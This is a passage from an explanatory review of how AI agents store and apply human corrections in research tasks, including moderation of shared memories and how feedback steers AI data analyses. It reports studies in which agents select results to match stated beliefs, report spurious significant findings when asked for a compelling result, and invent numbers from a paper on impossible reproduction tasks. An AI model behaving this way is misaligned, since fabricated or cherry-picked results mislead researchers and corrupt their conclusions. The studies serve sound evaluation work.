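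The last step changed the wording of the corrections, their timing and the handling of conflicts at once, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the final 13 points. The same team built the system, the benchmark and the scoring rules. Each scenario started with an empty store, while a research team's store would contain corrections from many unrelated tasks. Encouragingly, compliance stayed between 93% and 97% when the team repeated the test with five other models.

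None of the scenarios involved scientific research, and the scores measured whether the agent followed corrections, regardless of whether those corrections were right. If a reviewer had taught the agent to count every readmission twice, it would have scored 100% by doing so.

### Checking whether the agent followed the rule

Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap between having a rule and following it. In two months of one person's conversations with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which the person corrected something an agent had done. They used these to make 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. They left the relevant correction out of each task, then gave it to six models in different ways.

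| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check on whether the agent followed them | 70.1% |

An agent failed almost half of the checks even with every rule in its context window. Giving it only the relevant rules didn't help, so the number of rules wasn't the problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then forgot it, while others prioritized finishing the task over following it.

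TellOnce tries to turn each rule into a check. For example, one user asked the agent to "preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed" in a project. The check compares the file before and after an edit. It fails if the workaround is still there but the explanation is gone, and passes if the agent has only reworded the explanation. If the earlier version of the file is missing, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as a pass.

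Before using such a check, TellOnce generates three to nine examples of edits that should pass, fail or fall outside the rule. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if all the labels match those answers and the check itself gives the right result every time. If TellOnce can't produce a reliable check, it gives the agent the rule as text.

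For the heart failure review, a similar check after each extraction could confirm against the cited table that the count covers only heart failure admissions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test data extraction, but this check would be easier than many of theirs because the evidence is in one place.

The main experiments used simulated users with fixed preferences. The agents received corrections on one set of tasks, then worked on new tasks with their stored rules frozen. On the ClawArena benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in every round without memory and in 81.5% of rounds with PGMem, the best competing memory system. Giving the model all of TellOnce's rules as plain text reduced this to 58.7%, and the full system, which adds checks, reduced it to 39.2%. Most of the improvement came from having clear rules, but the checks also helped substantially. On travel-planning tasks,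 the full system's advantage was much smaller, with a violation rate of 12.6% against PGMem's 15.6%.

Following more preferences barely changed how well the agents did the tasks. Corrections about cleaning up files don't make an analysis more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also tested feedback that pointed out problems in the work, which is closer to what a research reviewer provides. After learning from 60 coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on new tasks rose from 37.0 to 38.6 on the first attempt, and from 62.8 to 68.2 after further feedback. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gained 1.8 points on the first attempt but only 0.6 after further feedback.

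The 70% in Zhou and colleagues' first test and the 95% in Decision Context come from different tasks, so they don't show which system is better. The 70% also reflects a single person's preferences. Neither figure is high enough for a team to assume that a stored correction has taken effect, especially if one wrong count could change the pooled result.

### Definitions and notes in EviSearch

In a systematic review, many lasting corrections concern what a table column means. EviSearch, the system for prostate cancer trials, drafts a definition for each column from the headings and one example row. It then prompts the table's owner to clarify anything ambiguous, revises the definitions and locks them as a numbered version.

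Conventions that affect more than one definition go into knowledge notes. Each note covers one topic and lists the columns it applies to and any exceptions. Some notes explain what a column means, and every agent receives these. Others explain where to find a value or how to assemble it. The agent that chooses the final value doesn't see this second kind during its own extraction, so that it won't copy the other agents' method. When a reviewer edits a note, the system logs who made the change and why. Every extraction run also records a *fingerprint*, a short code that identifies the exact version of the notes it used. If someone questions a value a year later, the team can check which conventions applied at the time.

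Ahuja and colleagues measured 89.91% accuracy with automatically drafted definitions. Three rounds of review raised it to 91.04%, and adding the knowledge notes raised it to 91.70%. Together, the two changes removed about 18% of the errors.

The reviewer was one of the authors, not a clinician who needed the table for a guideline. They never saw the reference answers or the scores, but they could read the trial papers, so the definitions may fit those papers better than they would fit new papers. The gain from the notes is small compared with the noise, since two runs of the finished system differed by 0.36 points. The third round of review made the search agent slightly less accurate on its own (91.23%, down from 91.80%), although the combined result improved. A team that edits its definitions should therefore re-extract some papers it has already checked, to see whether the new wording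 has introduced errors.

### Spreading a revised criterion across a review

Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a much larger collection in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of research on how heat from buildings, traffic and industry warms cities. Claude Opus extracted data from 577 papers under three headings: how much heat a city releases, how strongly temperatures respond, and whether the warming leads to more heat, for example through air conditioning. The researchers then checked the data against the papers and endorsed, modified or rejected each part.

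The researchers chose "modify" or "reject" in 627 of their 959 decisions (65%), so they were not simply approving whatever the model produced. The 65% is not an error rate, because it doesn't separate minor edits from wrong values and the researchers were revising their own criteria as they worked.

They also used these decisions to improve the instructions. One reviewer noticed that the system had recorded temperature responses from papers in which the warming came from urbanisation in general, with no separate estimate for the heat people release. Deleting those values would have fixed only those papers, so the team added a criterion to the extraction prompt. It required a paper to attribute the warming to the released heat itself, and the heat and temperature figures to cover matching areas and periods. Later runs applied this criterion to the rest of the collection.

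Li and colleagues argue that the main benefit of having people in the loop is that they can improve the model's instructions. A better instruction can improve the outputs for every paper, whereas the work of correcting outputs individually grows with the number of papers. People still had a lot to do, because the 129 candidate values that they and the model found for the temperature response went through three rounds of verification, which left 79 estimates from 42 papers.

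A new criterion can also make correct values wrong, so the team needs a way to compare versions. Li and colleagues had an early prompt that counted too many papers as evidence that warming leads to more heat. They saved the correction as a new version of the prompt, re-extracted data from the affected papers and kept the old results. By comparing the two sets of results, they found three papers that belonged in a different category.

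They describe a human mistake as the most consequential silent error of the project. Someone had miscalculated a summary statistic, and nobody noticed for months. Because they had saved every intermediate step, they could use the same records to trace where the number had gone wrong. They then moved all their summary statistics into one file that software checks automatically.

Li and colleagues didn't measure accuracy before and after their revisions, so the evidence that the revisions helped is the researchers' own judgement. It also comes from one team working on one topic.

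### A correction file that survives every run

Re-extracting a collection can overwrite values that people have already fixed by hand. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a simple solution. The digital reader covers a group of Hindu scriptures and the philosopher Śaṅkara's commentaries on them. Clicking on a Sanskrit word shows its parts, grammar and meaning. Software and a language model produced these analyses, including entries for 95,587 different word forms in the commentaries.

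The system exports the 1,687 entries with the lowest confidence to a spreadsheet, with up to three passages in which each word occurs. An expert in Sanskrit corrects each entry or marks it as fine. The corrections go into a separate file, which the software applies last whenever it rebuilds the reader, replacing the model's output and adding a "reviewed" badge to the entry. The team could switch to a new model and regenerate everything without losing any corrections. Unlike a rule in a prompt, a correction stored this way doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

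Maharaj concludes that the reader can only get more accurate as scholars use it, but this is true only if the corrections are right everywhere they apply. A wrong correction would also survive every rebuild. The file stores one analysis per word form, but some forms mean different things in different passages, so an expert who fixes a word for one passage can make it wrong in another. Experts have also not yet measured the reader's accuracy in a study.

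The heart failure team can avoid this by making its entries more specific. "Telemonitoring group: 31 admissions" could be applied to the wrong result if a paper reports both six-month and twelve-month results. An entry should identify the trial, group, outcome and length of follow-up. It should also give the value it replaced and cite the page that supports the correction, so that someone can check it if the journal later publishes an erratum.

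### Changing the classifier itself

Some classifiers compare each new case with a store of examples, so a person can correct the classifier by editing the store. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) tested this on photographs of factory products in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*. Their classifier stores numerical descriptions of small patches from photographs of good products. It flags a new photograph if any patch is too different from everything in the store. When it flags a good product by mistake, the correction adds descriptions of patches from that photograph to the store and takes effect immediately.

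This worked best when the store was small. When each product started with ten photographs, simulated corrections improved detection for 12 of 15 products and didn't significantly harm any. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a classifier trained on a full set of photographs.

When the system started with a full set, the same corrections improved detection for four products and made it significantly worse for four others. Most of the added patches duplicated existing ones, which disrupted decisions that had been correct. When Abbas and colleagues added only patches that differed enough from the existing ones, detection became significantly worse for just one product. Corrections for missed defects, which removed stored patches resembling the defect, had almost no effect.

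Once a photograph's patches are in the store, the classifier recognises that photograph almost perfectly, but this doesn't show how well it recognises new ones. The researchers therefore measured the improvement on photographs that had played no part in the corrections. Research teams should likewise judge a store of corrections on papers nobody has corrected yet, such as the five new trials. The feedback in this study was simulated and always right, so real reviewers would probably do somewhat worse.

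Retraining changes the model's weights, so the system no longer has to retrieve the correction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor consider it a poor way to adapt a language model to one user, because it is expensive and can make the model forget other things. Retraining makes more sense for a smaller, specialised model that a team controls and corrects often.

*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reuse corrections in models that label each part of an image as sky, trees, buildings and so on. A person corrects a mislabelled region, such as a blue building that the model labelled as sky. The correction becomes a training example, and software copies it to similar regions in other images. The method added up to 9 points out of 100 to a standard score for how well the labelled areas match the true ones, with a quarter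 to a third of the annotation work that ordinary retraining requires.

Copying a correction to similar regions can introduce new errors, because the software judges similarity by colour and texture, which are often the features that misled the model. Correcting one patch of blue from "sky" to "building" could also relabel blue patches that really are sky.

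## Moderating stored corrections

Suppose the heart failure team expands its review to 300 papers and calculates a risk ratio for each. In 40 of them, all from one research network, the results table lists the comparison group first. The system reads the first column as the telemonitoring group, so those 40 risk ratios are inverted. A reviewer notices this in one paper and writes, "The first column is the comparison group." The system stores the remark as a rule for the whole review, so its next run corrects the 40 risk ratios but inverts the other 260.

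If telemonitoring lowers the risk of admission by 20% in every trial, the correct risk ratio is 0.80 and the reversed one is 1.25. With equal weight on each paper, the pooled risk ratio was 0.85 before the correction and is 1.18 after it, which would mean that telemonitoring raises the risk of admission.

A mistaken edit to one paper would have left the other 299 alone, whereas the rule will also reverse papers that the team adds next year. The rule's errors are also harder to notice, because all 260 wrong results agree. The 40 right ones look like outliers, so a reviewer who investigates unusual results will open the papers that need no fixing. Comparing two agents won't help if both have received the rule. Checking five randomly chosen papers would help, since the chance that all five come from the 40 is about one in 30,000, but a team that thinks it has just fixed a problem may not check.

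*Moderation* is the work of deciding which corrections enter a shared store, and revising or removing those already there.

### Four faults and how they show

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The correction was wrong | A reviewer misread a table and swapped two counts that were right | The cited page contradicts it, even for the paper that prompted it |
| Its scope is too broad | The column rule covers 300 papers instead of 40 | It works in the original paper, but values that used to be right have changed elsewhere |
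| It has gone out of date | The journal published an erratum after the team fixed a count | It matches the old version of the source but not the current one |
| It conflicts with another user's | One reviewer counts all admissions and another only those for heart failure | The same question gets different answers, depending on who asks or which rule the software retrieves |

How to fix a stored correction depends on what is wrong with it. If the team deleted the column rule, the original 40 errors would come back, so the team should narrow the rule's scope instead.

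It isn't always obvious which stored record caused a bad result. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing or changing one record, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent plans a different action. If it does, the system checks whether the record is still valid. It looks up facts that a computer can verify and asks the developer about anything that depends on the developer's intentions. On 150 coding tasks with corrupted records, the same agent did 93.3% correctly with this system and 38.7% without it. Coding is a favourable case, because it is easier for software to check whether a setting has changed than whether a trial's definition of "admission" fits the review.

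Out-of-date corrections are difficult to handle because often nobody says they have expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 everyday scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact untrue without mentioning it. The best model tested answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new evidence but didn't act on it. Newer models may do better, but a team shouldn't rely on the model to notice that a rule no longer applies.

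### What agents do with faulty memories

Agents often follow a wrong memory once it is in the context window. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models tasks on websites, with or without a short note of advice presented as past experience. Some notes were helpful, and others were plausible but wrong for the task. In a set of 77 tasks, the agents followed the wrong advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the model.

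The stronger models followed the wrong advice about as often as the weaker ones, but their success rates fell further when they did. Where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate was 23.5%, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without a note. For the weakest model, the rates were 21.3% and 23.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues had chosen those 77 tasks because notes tended to change their outcome, so those results may exaggerate the effect. They therefore built 231 new tasks and wrote the notes before testing any models. Wrong notes lowered the success rates of four models by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points, and helpful notes raised them by 25.5 to 30.7 points. Notes about a different task made little difference. Wrong notes were most harmful when they recommended something the agent could do immediately.

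A warning to "verify before acting" only partly solved the problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11.0, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 39% of the notes are wrong. A team with that many wrong notes should clean up its store before working on the wording of warnings.

All of this concerns web browsing, and an agent with the trial paper open may be better at rejecting a wrong rule. Tests of TellOnce showed that agents also ignore many valid rules, so a team can't assume that an agent will follow good corrections and ignore bad ones.

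False claims can also survive evidence against them. Some agents keep a running summary of what has happened and rewrite it after every step. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model in a text-based environment whose summary wrongly placed it in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The model then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary had the right room but still listed something in the pot. The false claim about the pot persisted even as the model repeatedly observed that the pot was empty, then became vague and disappeared without the model ever correcting it. The error about the room came back later.

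Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often. Still, the run is a good reason to store each correction as a separate entry, so that a model can't reword it unnoticed when updating a summary.

#### Errors that outlive the rule

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that write rules from their own experience. A wrong rule can lead an agent to act badly, and the software records what the agent did. A model may later read that record and write a new rule with the same mistake, even if someone has since deleted the old rule. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

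Three models practised simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments for ten rounds, and were then tested on new tasks with their memories frozen.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

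Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later tasks. Storing it lowered success by 3.3 to 28.0 points in all four combinations of model and task they tried.

These results show that stored rules can do harm, but they don't show that error reproduction is the reason. In most of the settings Wang and colleagues examined, rules with at least one "parent" rule linked to failure were more likely than other rules to be linked to failure themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. They treat this only as an association, since difficult tasks could explain both links. In a separate test, one model completed 23% of 30 tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed only about one fewer task with the wrong rules than with none, so this test is much stronger evidence that correct rules help than that wrong ones hurt.

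The agents in the main experiment wrote their rules without human help. A reviewer's correction with a page reference should be right more often than those rules, but if it is wrong, a model can still draw new rules from work that followed it.

### Approval before saving, or automatic saving

Lightdash, a company whose software answers questions about business data, has tried two ways of moderating stored corrections. In July 2026, *Agent memory* described an agent that saved a correction only if the user approved it. The correction then applied to all future conversations with that agent. By September, Lightdash had made saving automatic. A language model checks a conversation for anything worth saving a few hours after the last message, but what it saves now affects only the person who had that conversation.

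Lightdash dropped approval for personal memories but requires it for shared ones. To share a memory with everyone on a project, someone has to nominate it. A reviewer then sees the exact change it would make to a shared file. The change takes effect only once it has been approved and then merged.

The case for automatic saving is that people forget to save corrections, or don't bother. If each correction needs approval, they may start clicking "approve" without reading. Lightdash lets users catch some mistakes later by showing a link beside any sentence that relies on a memory. They can open the memory, see why the system saved it and retire it.

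The case for approval is stronger in research, because even a personal memory can affect the whole team through the table or paper its owner produces. An approver can also notice that "the first column" refers to 40 papers, which is hard to tell from the remark alone.

There is a little evidence that screening helps. In one shopping test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule before it entered the store, and the success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to their own system, which otherwise discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Human approvers might choose different rules than GPT-5.5 did.

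A reasonable compromise is to save formatting preferences automatically for the person who stated them. A correction to a value or definition can take effect immediately in the current session, but a second person should approve it before it applies to later runs or anyone else's work.

### When two users disagree

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Decision Context, stores every user's rule and chooses between conflicting ones when someone asks a question. It uses the asker's own rule if there is one. Otherwise it uses the rule supported by a majority of the corrections, and if there is no majority, it applies neither.

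This works well for formatting. If Ana wants risk ratios to two decimal places and Ben wants three, both can have what they want without misleading anyone.

It works badly for facts. Suppose the system extracted 44 admissions for the telemonitoring group of one trial. Ana changes this to 31, and Ben changes it to 38 because he read the twelve-month table by mistake. When they each ask for the pooled risk ratio, they get different answers from the same papers, and neither has any reason to suspect it. Their colleague Carla, who has corrected nothing, still sees 44, which both of them rejected, because the vote is tied.

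A clear majority can also be wrong, because several reviewers can misread a confusing table in the same way. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system averaged 96% on tests of scope, which include conflicts between users, but none of their scores measure whether the rules were true.

For a disputed fact, the system should show everyone both values and the pages that support them, and calculate the pooled result with each. If the conclusion is the same, the team can resolve the dispute later. If not, someone has to check the paper. Checking a trial paper can't settle a disagreement over whether to count all admissions or only those for heart failure. The team has to choose one definition for the whole review, and can report the other as a separate analysis.

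### How a cancer database settles disputes

CIViC is a free database of published evidence on genetic variants in cancer. In 2019 it held more than 6,300 pieces of evidence on over 2,300 variants. *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer* (Danos, Krysiak and colleagues, 2019) describes how people add to and correct the database.

Contributors to CIViC need no special training. They can reject their own submissions, but only an editor can accept them. Anyone who suggests a change has to explain it in a comment, and editors have to fill out a conflict of interest statement. According to CIViC's *Becoming an Editor*, a contributor needs at least five accepted pieces of evidence to become an editor, and at least two existing editors and an administrator review each application.

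CIViC shows new evidence straight away. Its *Curating Evidence* explains that each new entry has a yellow label, which turns green when an editor accepts the entry. Readers can therefore use a new entry without mistaking it for a reviewed one.

Someone who disagrees with a CIViC entry can flag it, comment on it or propose a revision. Other users can join the discussion, and CIViC's *Participating* says that editors consider their comments before approving or rejecting the change. The aim is consensus, but an editor decides without counting votes. If the dispute is about whether a contributor submitted unchecked AI output, CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies* put the burden of proof on the contributor, who can appeal in the comments. Editors may use AI to find possible problems, but a person has to make the final decision.

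CIViC can also record disagreement between studies. Each piece of evidence is linked to its source and marked as supporting a claim or counting against it. A separate summary, called an assertion, draws on several pieces of evidence, so people can agree on what a paper reports without agreeing on what the whole literature means. CIViC also scores each variant by how much evidence it has, but Danos and colleagues note that the score ignores conflicts within that evidence. Researchers may therefore still disagree about a variant with a high score.

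These documents describe CIViC's rules but don't report how often editors reverse a decision, how long disputes last or how many errors remain.

### A moderation procedure

A research team can adapt much of this. The studies above support individual steps, but none tests the whole procedure. The record below shows the column rule after the team has narrowed its scope.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
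| Type | Fact about the papers (not a preference) |
| Correction | The first results column is the comparison group |
| Scope | The 40 papers from the network, listed by name |
| Evidence | Column headings on page 6 of the original paper, and in each of the other 39 |
| Author and approver | Proposed by Ana on 3 March, approved by Ben on 4 March |
| Version | 2, replacing version 1, which covered all 300 papers |
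| Review | 3 September, or when the network changes its table format |
| Used in | Extraction run 15 and the pooled estimate of 5 March |

#### Proposing and approving

Anyone on the team can propose a correction, but someone else should approve it after opening the cited evidence. Formatting preferences don't need this approval if they apply only to the person who stated them.

Software that stores corrections should check them for contradictions before it removes duplicates. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that, in a store shared by several agents, removing duplicates immediately could prevent a later check from finding contradictions. For example, the corrections "count all admissions" and "count only heart failure admissions" contradict each other, but they are similar enough that software might treat them as duplicates and discard one.

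#### Testing on known cases

Before approving a rule, the team should run the system with and without the rule on papers whose values the team has already confirmed, some within the rule's intended scope and some outside it. The rule should change the values within its scope as expected and leave the others unchanged. CIViC similarly requires contributors to test automated bulk edits on a representative sample first.

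Smaller mistakes in scope need a more targeted check. If the column rule covered 50 papers instead of the correct 40, it would reverse only ten papers wrongly, and a random sample of five from all 300 would miss all ten about 84% of the time. Sampling from the papers the rule changed would work better. A random ten of those 50 would include at least one mistake about 92% of the time.

#### Expiry

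Some corrections should expire on a set date and others after an event, such as an erratum or a new version of a database. Lightdash automatically retires memories about data fields that no longer exist. In a store of research corrections, an expired correction should go back to a reviewer instead of disappearing, because the mistake it fixed might return.

#### Rollback and re-running

To withdraw a correction, the team should mark it as retired and keep the record, including the reason. Peng and colleagues' system similarly keeps the original record and the evidence against it whenever it makes a repair. The team can then restore the previous version of the rules, which protects future runs but doesn't fix the wrong results already calculated with the correction.

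Re-running those results requires a list of everything that used the correction. For version 1 of the column rule, the list includes all 300 risk ratios, the pooled estimate, and any charts or draft sentences that rely on them. It also includes any rules that a model wrote after reading those results. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agent memory, calls this an open problem for shared memory. When someone retracts a contribution, the deletion has to reach every copy derived from it, and researchers rarely test whether it does.

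*PACMI* (2026) describes software that traces these dependencies. Each of the paper's 100 test cases has a chain of three memories, each relying on the one before, and new evidence that undermines the chain. Each case also has memories that should survive, including one that only resembles an invalid memory, because withdrawing too much would discard good corrections.

Software can't withdraw a number that someone has already sent outside the system. If Ana has emailed the pooled estimate of 1.18 to a colleague at another hospital, she has to send the corrected estimate herself.

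## Feedback that steers an analysis toward the expected result

A study can reach a biased result even if every correction in it passes moderation. Suppose the lead researcher of the heart failure review expects telemonitoring to reduce admissions, but the first pooled risk ratio is 0.97, which is close to no effect. She asks whether the small pilot trials belong in the analysis. Without them, the ratio is 0.92. She then suggests using twelve-month results, because some benefits may take time, and the ratio falls to 0.86 and becomes statistically significant. She accepts this result and starts writing.

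A colleague would probably have approved both of her requests, but she wouldn't have asked about the pilot trials if the first ratio had been 0.86. The results determined which choices she questioned and when she stopped, so the analysis was likely to end near the answer she expected. Rereading only the papers that show no benefit would bias the result, just as checking only the flagged abstracts did.

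### How reasonable choices produce false findings

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no effect" as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single planned test of a treatment that does nothing will give a significant result about 5% of the time.

With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who would accept only a reduction in admissions would reject half of those false positives, but she would still have a 40% chance of finding at least one that showed a reduction.

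Real alternative analyses aren't independent, because they mostly reuse the same patients. If the telemonitoring groups had fewer admissions by chance, they will probably still have fewer after the team drops the pilot trials. If the results of all 20 tests had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 15%, far below the 64% for independent tests but still three times the 5% expected from a single test.

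Twenty analyses is not many, because five choices with two options each already allow 32. The team could count all admissions or only those for heart failure, use six-month or twelve-month results, keep or drop the pilot trials, keep or drop trials with many dropouts, and choose between two standard ways of pooling the trials. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call such branching choices the "garden of forking paths".

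Human experts disagree for this reason even when they analyze the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

### The forking paths study

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an AI agent's stated beliefs affect which path it takes. They used four questions on which researchers have disagreed:

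| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | Social attitudes survey, about 152,000 people | Against and for immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health and nutrition survey | Against and for coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | US survey of about 51,000 high school students | Believer and sceptic |
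| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people in the American Gut Project | Believer and sceptic |

For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Nobody asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

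The reported results followed the beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average estimates of the opposing groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, those with opposing views differed by 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The agents still differed by 0.8 points after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare support.

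In the complete logs, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as they tried different models, and grew again when they chose what to report. At one point, two agents found almost the same negative link between immigration and welfare support. The agent with pro-immigration views, for whom this result was unwelcome, sensibly suspected that other differences between countries had caused it and decided to control for them. The agent with anti-immigration views treated the link as a finding without raising that concern.

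The instructions for every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective, so the belief might have had more influence than a hunch that a researcher mentions once.

#### Why reviewers didn't catch it

An AI reviewer, running on a different company's model, checked the 160 reports for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and Miao and colleagues based all the results above on those. Pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%), including analyses from both sides. The reviewers often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain.

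The reviewers had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and usually one could. The bias came from choosing that analysis out of 100, and a description of the chosen analysis doesn't include the other 99. Suppose two researchers submit identical reports, but one planned the analysis in advance and the other picked it from 100 because it gave the expected result. A reviewer looking for mistakes has to give both the same verdict, although the second researcher's p-value is much weaker evidence.

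Better reviewers wouldn't solve this, because analyses that pass review can still give opposite results. Miao and colleagues collected every model the agents had tried on the immigration question and removed those that failed review. Of the 4,392 analyses left, about 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The sign depended heavily on whether an agent measured the number of immigrants living in a country, which favoured negative estimates, or the number arriving, which favoured positive ones.

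### What newer agents do

The effect of a stated belief seems to have disappeared in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent in either group reported a significant result that matched its stated belief.

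New models can still select results when someone asks for an interesting one. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A correct test would give a significant result 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

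Bertran and colleagues found a similar contrast in about 5,000 runs with older models. The share of analyses supporting a hypothesis changed only modestly when agents were told it was plausible instead of implausible. The share was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when agents were urged to search hard for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. These figures, too, include only analyses that an AI auditor had accepted. A researcher who keeps asking for alternatives is therefore probably a bigger risk than one who only states an expectation.

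#### Do agents narrow the range of analyses?

If many researchers use the same few AI models, they might all analyse data in the same way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 runs each of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 20 human teams on the immigration question. The human teams fitted an average of 16 statistical models each, compared with 18 per run for Codex and 53 for Claude Code. Claude Code also used a wider mix of methods, while Codex's statistical models resembled one another more than the human teams' did.

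Both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than people did. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the agents rarely included Eastern Europe. A team that runs an agent 20 times to check whether a result is robust could therefore miss a choice that matters.

Telling these agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy didn't detectably change their estimates or conclusions. The researchers then asked them to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates barely changed, so comparing only the estimates would have missed the shift. Codex's share rose from 15% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

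Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to runs that left out a rule for what would count as support. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of Claude Code runs without a rule rose only from 9 to 12. Among runs with a rule, none of 11 supported the hypothesis under the normal prompt, but at least six of eight did under the confirmatory prompt. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, so having one in the plan was not enough.

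### When confirmatory prompts don't lower accuracy

Asking an agent to match an expected result does little harm if that result is right. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce specific results. Of the 221 tasks, 211 were reproducible. The other ten were missing data or code, so the correct answer was that the agent couldn't complete the analysis.

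The confirmatory prompt told agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the published ones. Those agents also received the paper, so the table includes a condition in which agents received the paper but not the confirmatory prompt.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
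| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy stayed stable for Claude Code and rose for Codex, mainly because Codex kept working instead of stopping when code failed to run. But on the impossible tasks, both agents sometimes invented results using numbers from the paper.

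The prompt doesn't seem to have caused this in Claude Code, which was wrong on more than a third of the impossible tasks when it had only the paper and did slightly better with the prompt. Codex seems to have done worse because of the prompt. These differences are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks, each run three times.

The stable overall accuracy is weak evidence about the heart failure review. In the reproducible tasks, the supplied code produced the published result, so feedback that pushed the agent toward that result also pushed it toward the right answer. In the heart failure review, the lead researcher's expectation may be wrong, and there is no original code to check it against. The results on the impossible tasks are still a reason to withhold the expected number from the agent when seeking an independent check.

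### Remedies and their limits

#### A plan fixed in advance

Before anyone sees a pooled result, the team can write down which trials and outcomes to include, how to pool them and what result would count as support. If the team sticks to that one analysis, the p-value keeps its usual meaning.

The team has to provide the analysis plan, and someone has to enforce it. In the many-analyst study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its own plans implied, and human teams ran 1.8 times as many as theirs. Software could apply the rule for drawing the final conclusion, so that the agent can't ignore it.

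A plan can't anticipate every problem, such as someone taking off their watch for a few days. The team can still change the analysis after seeing the results, but it should also report the planned analysis and say when it made the change. Alternatively, the team can explore one part of the data freely and test the resulting idea on the rest. This works well with thousands of patients but poorly with 30 trials, because each part would be small.

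#### A log of every analysis tried

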